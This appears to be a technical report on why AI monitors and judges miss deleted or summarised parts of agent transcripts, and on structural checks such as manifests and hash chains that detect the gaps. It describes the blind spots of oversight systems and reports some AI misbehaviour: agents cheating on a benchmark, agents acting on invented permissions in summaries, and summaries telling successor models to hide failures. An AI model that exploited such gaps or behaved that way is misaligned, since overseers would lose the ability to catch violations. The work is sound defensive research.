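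The low scores on pull requests came almost entirely from poor precision. With the original prompt, the model identified 99.9% of the missing lines, but it listed 13 lines per case as missing when fewer than 4 were. A monitor that behaved like this would report many gaps in an intact transcript, and its operators would soon ignore its reports. Neither this rerun nor the tests by Tong and colleagues cover models released after May 2026, so today's best models may do better.

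### The attention-gap hypothesis

Fu and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that most language models use to draw on the text they have received. Each token in the input has a key, a list of numbers that represents it. As the model processes a token, it compares a query with the available keys and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. The model can attend to an inserted line because the line's tokens have keys, but a removed line leaves no keys at the gap to attend to.

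To test this, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of underscores. The scores of three models rose by a relative 35.7% on average, or about 16 percentage points. With the worded marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%.

The result fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a marker also shows where each gap is. That would help any reader, whatever was causing the difficulty.

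Strong scores on unmarked gaps would count against the hypothesis if the models still relied on attention. The near-perfect results on poems and numbers in *Croissant Tasks* are evidence of this kind, although they come from a single rerun. A model may be able to work around the problem by looking for each line of the original in the copy. Fu and colleagues suspected something similar when they saw reasoning models produce several times more text than the document contained, but reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% in their tests.

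Tong and colleagues found another result that the hypothesis does not predict. They inserted a space after the first character of some words and code names in both versions of each document. On pull requests, all three models got better at finding removed lines as the number of spaces increased. The gaps were still unmarked, so the improvement must have another cause. Tong and colleagues think the spaces broke long code names into pieces that the models could process more easily. Some of the difficulty with code therefore seems to come from matching the lines that are still present.

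Running the benchmark on models built without attention would test the hypothesis more directly. If those models did equally badly, the hypothesis would be much less plausible. Even if it is correct, it explains only why models miss deletions when they can compare the text with the original. A monitor that doesn't have the original can't make that comparison, whatever its architecture.

### Checking a text against its source

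Some judges receive the text under review and the source it was written from, but not the complete version of the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., August 2026) tested such judges on clinical notes of the kind AI systems write from recorded consultations. The judge received the consultation transcript and a note with one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 293 notes and an added or altered statement in 202.

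The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices. Depending on the prompt, the judge assessed either whether the note was faithful to the consultation or whether it was both faithful and complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first.

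Fox and colleagues first measured paired discrimination, the share of cases in which the judge scored the flawed note below a correct version of the same note, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge has no correct version to compare a note with, so its accuracy in flagging single notes matters more than its paired results. The design with the best paired result flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the correct ones.

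The obvious fixes did little. Asking about completeness made the judges flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Combining eight answers raised paired discrimination by an average of 0.036. Fox and colleagues also tested a judge already in commercial use, whose prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. In every version, the judge flagged 12.1% of the correct notes, which is above the 10% they consider usable.

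They then tried GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes it led to. Its best new prompt for an ordinary judge improved paired discrimination by 0.004 on consultations GEPA had not used, far less than the variation between runs.

The failure on single notes depends partly on the model. With a Gemini-family judge, two of the designs still scored lower on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on added or altered statements (at least 0.95). But one of them flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%. Reasoning could not be switched off for that model, which may account for some of the difference.

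### Turning an absence into a list of checks

The judge did better when Fox and colleagues had it list the facts established in the consultation and look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. Each check concerns a specific fact that is either in the note or not, so the judge no longer has to find a gap.

They did this in two ways. The first was a pipeline of several calls. A model lists the facts without seeing the note, then a second stage removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then checks whether the note includes each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

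The second way uses a single call with a prompt that tells the judge to make the list and do the checks itself. GEPA produced this prompt in an earlier search, where it seemed useless because the judge had only 1,024 tokens for its answer and no reasoning. With reasoning and 12,000 tokens, the same prompt worked much better.

| Method | Paired discrimination, omissions | Paired discrimination, added or altered content | Notes with omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged |
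|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Single call | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Pipeline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |

The single call caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content because an invented statement does not make any listed fact absent, so it needs a second judge to check for those errors.

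Much of the gain came from the separate verdicts. On a smaller set of notes, giving an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an overall score. If this carries over to monitors, "Is there a message in which the user permits this deletion?" is a better question than "Is this transcript complete?"

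Both methods still missed most omissions, and their thresholds did not transfer to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 22.4% of those with no known error and the single call flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may have been correct, since real notes leave out more than the test notes and the earlier review of the real notes probably missed some errors. After Fox and colleagues reset the single call's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

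The main unsolved case is a fact that has been deleted from one place but is restated elsewhere. For example, an examination finding may be missing from the examination section but still appear in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single call flagged four, about as many as it would wrongly flag among 57 correct notes.

Fox and colleagues consider such a note deficient even though the fact is still in it. In 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a reader who checked only the expected section would miss it.

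Restatements are a more serious problem in an agent's transcript because they may come from a less reliable author. Suppose the user's permission is missing but the agent later writes that the user approved the deletion. A monitor checking for permission could accept the agent's word alone, even if the user had approved something narrower. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read the agent's own messages, but a monitor that does should at least check who wrote the evidence it relies on.

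The larger obstacle is that the remedy requires the source. In the clinical study, the judge could build its list from the whole consultation. A monitor with a truncated transcript has only the equivalent of the note. If it built its list from the transcript, every item would be present there, so the check would not reveal the missing text.

A monitor could build a shorter list from the rules instead. If a rule requires permission before a deletion, the monitor can look for that permission. But failing to find it does not show that the user never gave it, and Im's verifier made the mistake of assuming otherwise about the identity check. The list is useful for showing what evidence a verdict needs, but it cannot help the monitor notice missing text that no rule calls for, such as one line of a directory listing.

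### Reading with neither original nor source

The closest published test is *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), in which Napa, Singh and colleagues altered the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, then asked the model whether anyone had changed it. They used four open-weight models and three sets of exam questions. They left half of the texts intact, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

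In one condition, Napa and colleagues deleted the second half of the reasoning, which should be easy to notice because the reasoning would often stop before reaching an answer. Even after the models were warned that the text might have been altered, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. The models did better on the third, a mathematics competition. In early trials without the warning, their accuracy was at chance throughout, and the researchers dropped the no-warning condition.

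Additions were again easier to find than deletions. When asked to locate a single missing step, the models were right in only a few percent of cases. They located an added step unrelated to the problem between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. In a related test, where the added step was relevant to the topic but did not follow from the reasoning, their detection accuracy was well below chance. The models seem to detect text that looks out of place, and a clean deletion may not leave any.

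It is uncertain how far this applies to monitors. Each tool call in a transcript should have a result, so some gaps may be easier to see than in a chain of thought. But the models did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's, so the results may apply to reading in general. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading proprietary models, whose reasoning outsiders cannot replace, and they did not train any model for the task. For now, an operator has little reason to expect a monitor to report a gap unprompted. A warning in the prompt is easy to add, but on this evidence it would help only modestly.

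*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a comparison that looks more encouraging at first. Five LLM judges scored feedback that small language models wrote for dental hygiene students. In 35 cases, the feedback was cut off at a limit of 1,536 tokens. The judges scored these responses against the same criteria as 365 others that had finished normally.

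All five judges marked the truncated responses lower for following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four also marked them lower for relevance, by 0.37 to 0.55, but the fifth, Granite-4.2-30B, barely changed its relevance mark.

These drops probably have little to do with the truncation itself. Nearly all the truncated responses contained their feedback, followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text up to the limit. A judge could penalise that text without noticing that the response ended abruptly, and none of the criteria covered whether a response had been cut short. All 35 responses came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and DeShong and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals because there were so few.

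Marks for completeness moved by less than 0.06, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the truncated responses slightly higher marks than the others. DeShong and colleagues count this as a failure of that judge. But if the feedback was already finished when the unrelated text began, little of value was missing, and a high mark could be correct. The study therefore does not show whether judges notice truncation. A fairer test would cut good responses at random points and compare each with its full version.

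### Which cuts leave a trace

The possible cuts to the staging-folder session differ greatly in how much they leave for a reader to notice.

If the software drops the first hundred entries, the transcript opens in the middle of a task with no request from the user. The agent may also refer to the lost part, for example by writing that it will clear the staging folders "as you approved earlier". A monitor can find such a phrase because it is in the remaining text, and developers could prompt the monitor to look for references to messages it has not received. The phrase is evidence that something is missing, but it does not establish whether the user approved anything, or what they approved.

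A log that stops after entry 200, shortly before the deletion, is harder to recognise as truncated. The monitor has reason to suspect a cut if the last entry mentions a planned step that never follows. But if that entry records a finished step, the log looks like one from a session that ended normally or is still running.

Entry 140 is the directory listing that shows the link to customer data. If the software drops the whole entry, the agent's command may remain with no result after it. The agent might also mention the link in its next message, and the monitor would then learn of the danger from that message. If the agent doesn't mention the link and the software has also removed the command, the entries on either side could read as continuous.

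The worst case is a cap that removes only the end of the listing, including the line with the link. Unless the cut falls in the middle of a name, the shorter listing looks normal, because a folder can contain any number of files. More careful reading would not help, and neither would a warning or a list of checks drawn from the rules. A missing beginning is the easiest loss to notice and mostly causes false alarms, but the missing line leads the monitor to give an unsupported clearance.

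## Detecting gaps from the structure of the record

A directory listing that has lost its last lines can look normal to any reader, but a program can detect the loss by comparing the listing's length with the length the tool originally returned, without interpreting the text. Engineers have used checks like this on web traffic and security logs for decades, and most of these checks would work on an agent's transcript.

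### What a completeness check tests

A completeness check uses ordinary code to test whether the monitor received everything the logging software recorded. It does not test whether the record is true. An agent's false claim that "all tests passed" can still reach the monitor intact. The check also does not test coverage, which is whether the software recorded everything that happened.

Auditors use "completeness" more broadly. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) borrows two terms from an auditing standard: "occurrence", which means that the recorded events happened, and "completeness", which means that the record includes every event. Completeness in this sense is what this report calls coverage.

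A record that passes both tests supports verdicts that a fragment cannot. Under the rules Zhao and colleagues propose, an auditor can find a violation based on a missing step, such as an email nobody approved, only if the log that should contain the approval is complete for the relevant period.

The check has to run on the text that goes into the monitor's prompt, after the last step that could shorten it. For example, a check on the answers that Pall's software saved would have missed the second cut, which happened on the way to the judge.

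### Entry numbers and declared lengths

The simplest method is to number the entries as the software records them. If a monitor receives entry 139 followed by entry 141, one entry is missing, and if the first number is 101, the beginning is missing. Numbering alone doesn't show whether the end is missing, because the first 200 entries of a long session have the same numbers as a complete session of 200. The software also has to record the total number of entries, and it should store that total separately so that a cut that removes the last entries doesn't remove the total too.

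An entry can also be present but shortened, which numbering does not reveal. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, has ways to detect this. Under the IETF's *HTTP/1.1*, the current standard, a server can declare a message's length in advance, and the message is incomplete if fewer bytes arrive. If the server doesn't know the length yet, it can send the message in chunks, each preceded by its size, and finish with a chunk of size zero. The message is incomplete if that final chunk never arrives. In either case, the receiving program must record the message as incomplete.

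An agent's session is like the second case because nobody knows its length until it ends. The logging software could store the length of each entry as it arrives and add a closing entry at the end. A program could then have used the stored lengths to detect the shortened output that led Im's verifier to reject a valid order change. The software must measure the length when the tool returns the output, because a length measured after trimming will always match the trimmed entry.

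Older logs usually lack declared lengths, but an operator can still count the entries that are exactly as long as a suspected cap, as Pall did.

### Tool calls without results

Each tool call in a transcript normally has an identifier, which its result repeats, so code can list every call without a result and every result without a call. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes responses that contain a call to a tool on Anthropic's servers, such as a web search, that has not run yet. Only the unmatched identifier shows that the result is missing, so developers have to compare identifiers to find the gap.

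Pairing calls with results does not detect a cut that removes both a call and its result, or one that only shortens a result. It can also raise a false alarm at the end of an unfinished session, where the last call may still be running.

A bigger problem is that software often repairs broken pairs before anyone checks them. Anthropic's interface rejects a conversation in which a tool call lacks its result, according to *Troubleshooting tool use*. A program that has lost a result must therefore supply a substitute before the agent can continue. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inserts synthetic tool results for Anthropic's and Google's models and may insert results labelled "aborted" for OpenAI's, as its *Transcript hygiene* documents.

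These repairs keep the agent running, but a repaired transcript will pass a pairing check. If a deletion finished and only its result was lost, the label "aborted" could also mislead a monitor into thinking the deletion never happened.

OpenClaw also drops tool calls that have no arguments, which removes the evidence that a call was only partly saved. If a conversation for a Google model starts with the agent's message, OpenClaw adds a short user message before it. This hides one of the few obvious signs that the beginning is missing.

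Most of these changes affect only the copy that OpenClaw sends to the model. When OpenClaw repairs the stored file, it keeps a backup of the original. A monitor should receive the stored record, or at least a list of the repairs, instead of the copy prepared for the agent. Developers who log what they send to the model's provider would log the repaired version.

### Stop reasons and truncation markers

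A model's own output can end early because it reached a limit, and then no complete version exists to compare it with. Model providers report this separately. Anthropic, for example, returns a stop reason with each response: "end_turn" means the model finished naturally, "max_tokens" means it reached the limit set for the response, and "model_context_window_exceeded" means it filled its context window. Anthropic advises developers to append a notice to any response that ended for either of the last two reasons.

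Saving this field would have shown Pall how often the models ran out of room while writing. It would probably also have exposed the five-token limit in Ballı's experiment, because nearly every false answer would have had a length limit as its stop reason.

A normal stop reason applies only to the response it belongs to. When a model uses Anthropic's own tools for a long time, the interface can pause and return the model's turn in several parts. Anthropic's sample code returns only the last part, though it comes with a warning to keep the earlier parts too. A developer who logged only the last part would have a record that is marked as finished normally but lacks most of the work.

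Software that shortens text on purpose can mark the cut. The software that runs MiroThinker, a research agent from MiroMind, limits the length of each tool output. According to *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), it adds "[Result truncated]" to every output it shortens, so that the agent can make a narrower request if it needs the rest. The agent also receives only its five most recent tool outputs, though it keeps all its own reasoning and actions. The paper describes the marker only for shortened outputs, not for the older ones that the software leaves out.

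MiroThinker's log still contains every output in full, so the operator can give the monitor the log instead of the agent's shortened view. The monitor may need both, since the log alone doesn't show what information the agent had when it acted.

A marker shows where text is missing, and models in AbsenceBench found missing lines much more easily when markers were present. But a marker inside the text is easy to fake. A web page could contain the words "[Result truncated]", or an attacker could add them to a file to make a complete output look truncated. It is safer to store the marker in a separate field that tools and agents cannot write to, and have the software add it to the prompt.

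### Hash chains and closing records

Numbers and lengths are enough to detect accidental changes, but someone altering the log deliberately could change the numbers too, so security engineers use hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a text. Changing any character changes the hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. With $e_i$ for the $i$-th entry and $\|$ for joining two texts, the rule is

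$$h_i = \mathrm{hash}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

starting from a fixed value $h_0$. If someone alters or removes entry 140, its hash and all the later ones stop matching. But $h_{200}$ depends only on the first 200 entries. Someone who deletes entries 201 to 300 leaves a chain in which every remaining hash is correct. As *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI-assisted genetic design, puts it, "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain".

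*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes an experiment that produced this failure. The system under test decided whether an agent's tool calls could run and stored each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to report a decision as saved slightly before it reached the disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, seven decisions the system had already sent out disappeared from the record, with at least one lost in each run. Every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the chain with a separate list kept by the program that had requested the decisions.

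Ma and Tsudik (2008) analysed deliberate truncation, which they call a truncation attack, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. An intruder wants to delete the newest entries because those record the break-in. Their remedy replaces separate proofs for each entry with a single tag covering the whole log. For each new entry, the machine combines the old tag with a code made from the entry and a secret key. It then derives the next key by a calculation that nobody can run backwards, and erases the old key and tag. An intruder who wanted to cut the log back to entry 200 would need the tag from that moment, which the machine has already erased.

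This protects only the entries written before the break-in, because from then on the intruder has the current key. An agent that controls the machine where its log is written could record whatever it liked from the start. The logging software and its keys therefore have to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

The machine could also stop logging, and the shorter log would still have a valid tag. Ma and Tsudik therefore have it write a closing entry, update the tag one last time and erase the key. For a transcript, the closing record would contain the number of entries and the last hash, signed with a key that the agent cannot use. A log without a closing record is unfinished, whatever the reason. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019) describe a "crash attack", in which an intruder alters the log and then crashes the machine so that the result looks like an ordinary failure.

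TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has a similar rule. An attacker who can't read or change the messages could still cut the connection and leave the recipient with an incomplete message. Each side must therefore send an alert called "close_notify" before it stops sending. If the connection closes without the alert, the recipient can't know whether everything arrived. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) keeps this requirement from the 2018 edition, RFC 8446.

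Many servers never send the alert, so Kelley (2023), in *std.crypto.tls.Client*, made it optional in the standard library of the Zig programming language, noting that programs catch truncation by comparing the number of bytes received with the length in the HTTP headers. Closing records for transcripts could fail in the same way. If a tenth of intact sessions end without a closing record because a laptop went to sleep, a missing record is weak evidence of a problem, and operators will learn to ignore it.

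The table shows which losses each check can detect, assuming that the software creates the numbers, lengths and hashes before anything cuts the text.

| Check | Missing beginning | Missing middle entry | Missing end | Shortened entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry numbers alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Entry numbers and a declared total | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pairing calls with results | If it splits a pair | If it splits a pair | If it splits a pair | No |
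| Declared length of each entry | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stop reason | No | No | No | If the model reached a limit |
| Truncation marker | If the software adds one | If the software adds one | If the software adds one | If the software adds one |
| Hash chain alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hash chain and closing record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Entry numbers, a total and a length for each entry catch every accidental loss that the hash chain in the last row catches. They are also easier to use on a record that the designers have shortened on purpose, because a trimmed entry no longer matches its hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, avoids this problem by hashing a fingerprint of the content instead of the content itself. An operator can then erase old content, mark it as erased and still verify the chain.

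### A manifest for the staging-folder session

A manifest is a short list, made as the software records a session, of what the full record contains. For the staging-folder session, part of it might look like this:

```
entries: 300, numbered 1 to 300
entry 8: user message, 212 characters
entry 139: tool call, 64 characters
entry 140: result of entry 139, 2,150 characters
entry 212: tool call, 71 characters
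closed normally after entry 300
```

If the software drops the first hundred entries, the numbering starts at 101 and the monitor has 200 of 300 entries. If it drops only the directory listing, number 140 is missing and the call in entry 139 has no result. If it caps outputs at 800 characters, the listing has lost 1,350 characters, a loss as easy to calculate as the others.

If a later step cuts the log after entry 200, the total exposes the cut. But if the logging program crashed at that point, it never wrote the closing line, and the code can report only that the record is unfinished. The session might even still be running. A verifier that approves actions before they run always works from an unfinished record, so it needs a running count. Before the deletion in entry 212, the count would be 211, so the code could report that a verifier with a 20-message window is missing the first 191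 entries.

The manifest should also list planned omissions. Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool outputs from the classifier, so a check that only pairs each tool call with its output would report a gap at every call. If the manifest includes the rule "tool outputs withheld", the check can report only the losses that the rule doesn't explain.

No published study appears to have tested manifests with AI monitors. Checking the input against a manifest is simple enough that it should work wherever the manifest is accurate, but it is unknown how often real pipelines would produce an accurate one.

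### Losses that pass every check

An event that the software never recorded leaves no missing number and no broken chain. The agent logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees that nobody can secretly change its entries, but the paper explicitly excludes any guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

One remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. An email that the gateway logged but the agent's log lacks reveals a gap in the agent's log, while one that appears only in the agent's log may never have gone out. In the staging-folder session, the storage service's log would show the deletion even if the agent's transcript stopped at entry 200. An action that bypasses both records would still go unnoticed.

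Another remedy is to record first and act afterwards. In its normal configuration, the system Shaw tested saves each decision to disk before returning it. If it can't save the decision, the agent's call either does not run or runs and leaves a gap marker, depending on the settings. Shaw crashed, froze and overloaded parts of the system in 70 runs, and every decision the system returned was in the record. Saving first limits the system's speed. On the one laptop used, it could sustain a median of about 58 decisions per second for a single customer while keeping delays short. A recorded approval also doesn't prove that the action took place, because the record lists decisions rather than actions, and 4,548 of the recorded decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting.

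The monitor's own alerts can go missing too. OpenAI runs a monitor on outside developers' agents and sends the developer an identifier for each alert, which the developer's software uses to look up the details. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says a "not found" error may mean a wrong identifier or wrong credentials, but that "missing, inaccessible, or incomplete records can return this error." It adds that "alert delivery and retrieval do not provide a complete audit history." The system also doesn't cover some requests, including all those made through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. A developer who has received no alerts therefore can't conclude that nothing went wrong.

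A summary can also pass every check. If software replaces 200 entries with a one-page description, that page can reach the monitor with the right number, length and hash even though it omits the link to customer data. The code can detect the omission only if the manifest covers the original entries.

Finally, a monitor can disregard an accurate notice. Han and colleagues told the monitors they tested which actions had not run yet and instructed them not to count missing outputs as errors, but the monitors still rejected nearly every correct batch of eight. HTTP makes the receiving program, rather than the person reading the page, responsible for recording that a message is incomplete. The code that finds a gap in a transcript could likewise attach it to the monitor's verdict, so that the operator sees that a "clear" covers only 200 of 300 entries.

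## When a summary replaces the record

A summary can pass every structural check and still leave out the decisive fact. Operators use summaries because full records are expensive to read. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reading one 800,000-token coding session costs $8 at the July 2026 price of Claude Fable 5. Martin and Roger found that monitors miss more dangerous actions in sessions of that length, so a good summary could in principle be cheaper and safer than the full text.

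### Summaries for monitors and summaries for agents

Some summaries are written for the monitor. The operator has a model read the session and describe it, and can tell the model to cover harm, permissions and outcomes. Others are a by-product of compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's history so that the agent can continue. The monitor later receives that same shortened version.

In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction. Eighteen include instructions to record the decisions made so far, and 17 include instructions to record the remaining work. The resulting summary helps the agent decide what to do next, but a monitor needs to know what the agent has already done and whether anyone allowed it.

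Either kind of summary can look complete. A truncated transcript sometimes shows where it was cut, but a summary that omits an event still reads smoothly. Headings such as "Constraints" make this worse because readers tend to assume that the list below is complete.

The summary's position can also mislead a monitor. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examined seven recorded Claude Code sessions, and every automatic compaction in them put the summary where the user's request normally goes. A monitor that assumes the user wrote any text in that position would mistake the agent's account of a permission for the permission itself.

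### Two histories with the same summary

A summary is not sufficient evidence if both an innocent session and a violating one could have produced it. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the argument for an agent that later needs a lost detail, and it carries over directly to monitors. Let $S$ be the process that turns a history into a summary. Because the summary is much shorter, many histories must share one. Suppose that

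$$S(H_1) = S(H_2),$$

where $H_1$ contains a violation and $H_2$ does not. A monitor that reads only the summary can't tell them apart, however capable it is.

For the staging-folder session, the summary might be "The user allowed the agent to clear staging folders, and the agent cleared them." That sentence is accurate whether the folder was an ordinary one or a link to live customer data.

The argument shows that a loss is possible, but not that it is likely. A summariser given the monitor's exact question could answer with a single bit, "violation" or "no violation", but it would then be doing the monitoring itself. It is harder to determine how much a summary must contain when the questions come after the summary is written.

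Tirmazi and colleagues study this as a game. One player reads the history and writes a message of at most $B$ bits. The other player must then answer a question, which the first player hadn't seen, from the message alone. They prove that the smallest $B$ for a given error rate equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the number of bits one party must send another who cannot reply. Researchers have known this quantity for many problems for years, and the lower bounds on it now apply to summaries too, for every possible reader of the summary.

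One of their examples adapts easily to monitoring. Suppose a monitor wants to be able to ask about any file on a system and learn whether the agent opened it. If the agent opened $N$ of $U$ files, a summary that always supports the right answer needs at least

$$N \log_2 (U/N)$$

bits. For 1,000 files out of a million, that is about 10,000 bits, or roughly 600 tokens even if every token, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, carried as much information as it could. Ordinary prose carries far less, and this covers only one type of question.

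Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it 15,000 items and told it that they would only ask whether a given item was on the list. Its error rate was close to that of random guessing, and much higher than that of a Bloom filter (a standard data structure for such questions) of the same size. They used a control experiment to trace the errors to the compaction. But a list of 15,000 equally important items is among the hardest things for a language model to summarise. A violation is often a single, conspicuous event, which a summariser is more likely to keep.

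The theory covers a single compaction. In practice, each new summary builds on the previous one, so later compactions can only lose more of the original. How quickly the errors grow is an open problem.

### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described an early deployed monitoring system that used summaries. Anthropic had just given Claude the ability to operate a computer by clicking and typing. A single click on a web page could be part of a software test or of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a classifier that reads one interaction at a time can't distinguish the two.

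The system first uses a model to compress each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on that user's overall activity. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions, which reviewers can open and check. It can also catch harms that nobody had listed in advance, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

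Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions, which came from real use and internal attack tests. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether harm had occurred and 98% complete enough, including summaries with minor deficiencies.

The 98% is encouraging, but Sumers and colleagues don't report harmful interactions separately, so it doesn't show how often the decisive evidence of a violation survived. Routine form-filling is probably easier to summarise completely than a subtle fraud. Even if the rate applied evenly, about six of the summaries behind a report on 300 interactions would be inadequate.

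The second-stage reports are harder to rate because they describe patterns. When reviewers agreed that a report indicated a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. The random sample is a good safeguard against selective citation, but it only covers users who already looked suspicious. If the summaries omitted the harmful act, nobody in this process would have had a reason to open the original interaction.

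Anthropic planned to extend the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to automate the measurement of summary quality, but it appears to have published no comparable results since. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its safety system partly around monitoring the full course of a session. OpenAI did not report a comparison with summaries, so this doesn't show that summaries failed.

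### What compaction drops

The best evidence on compaction comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran several models in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents, and varied how and when it compacted the history. In tasks from one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent had to rebuild a command-line tool from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. The first user message contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation.

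After a compaction, the agent kept these rules only if its summary included them. The summarisation prompt had an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every summary for each rule.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
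| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the judge. Where they differed, the judge had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary of a run to 1.93 in the tenth and 2.65 in the thirtieth. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule can rarely be recovered. Part of the rise may also come from a change in which models wrote the summaries. The two GPT models drop more rules than Opus 4.6, and they probably wrote most of the later summaries because they compacted much more often.

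This was hard to detect from task scores, which barely changed with the frequency of compaction for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent could recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions, recorded with Claude Code. From the text before a compaction, a model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated, and another model call checked whether the next summary preserved each one. About 81% survived (about 75% according to a judge from a different model family). The losses were very uneven:

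- 6.2% of specifications of what to build
- 35.9% of instructions about how to work
- 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change or do

These percentages are rough because even the largest category, specifications, had only about 96 constraints, but the roughly sixfold gap is still large.

This pattern is close to the worst possible for a monitor, which has to know the limits the user set, such as leaving the database alone or stopping for review before each commit. It rarely has to check whether the agent built the right feature. Without the user's limits in their input, most of the ScopeJudge models caught almost nothing.

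Rules may also go missing from summaries more often in sessions where the agent breaks them. In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't have started it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead contribute to the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it. They did not test this. If it is true, average survival rates overstate how often a rule survives in sessions where the agent violates it.

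### What compaction adds

Summaries can also contain permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open-weight models carry out invented office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. The agent wrote its own summary at compaction, and two AI readers compared the suspicious summaries with the ledgers.

On new tasks, the readers confirmed a false authorisation in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. They confirmed false restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%, respectively. These are minimum figures, because the readers examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged. In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary kept the approval, added a condition about a maintenance window, and left out the withdrawal.

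False authorisations were rare, but in two sets of replays, agents that continued from summaries containing them took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, the number fell to 7, and with the full history it was 0. A monitor that received the same summary would read an approval followed by the approved action, and would probably clear the action.

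Chu also cites two OpenAI reports on summaries written during training, some of which contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such content in 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading lowered the rate in later runs. The flagged summaries were bad evidence for a monitor in a different way, because the model was telling its successor to deceive.

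### Notices and verbatim messages

The simplest remedy is to tell the reader that the history is a summary. Pi, an open-source coding agent, opens each compacted history with a sentence saying so. Claude Code adds that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript, according to *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026).

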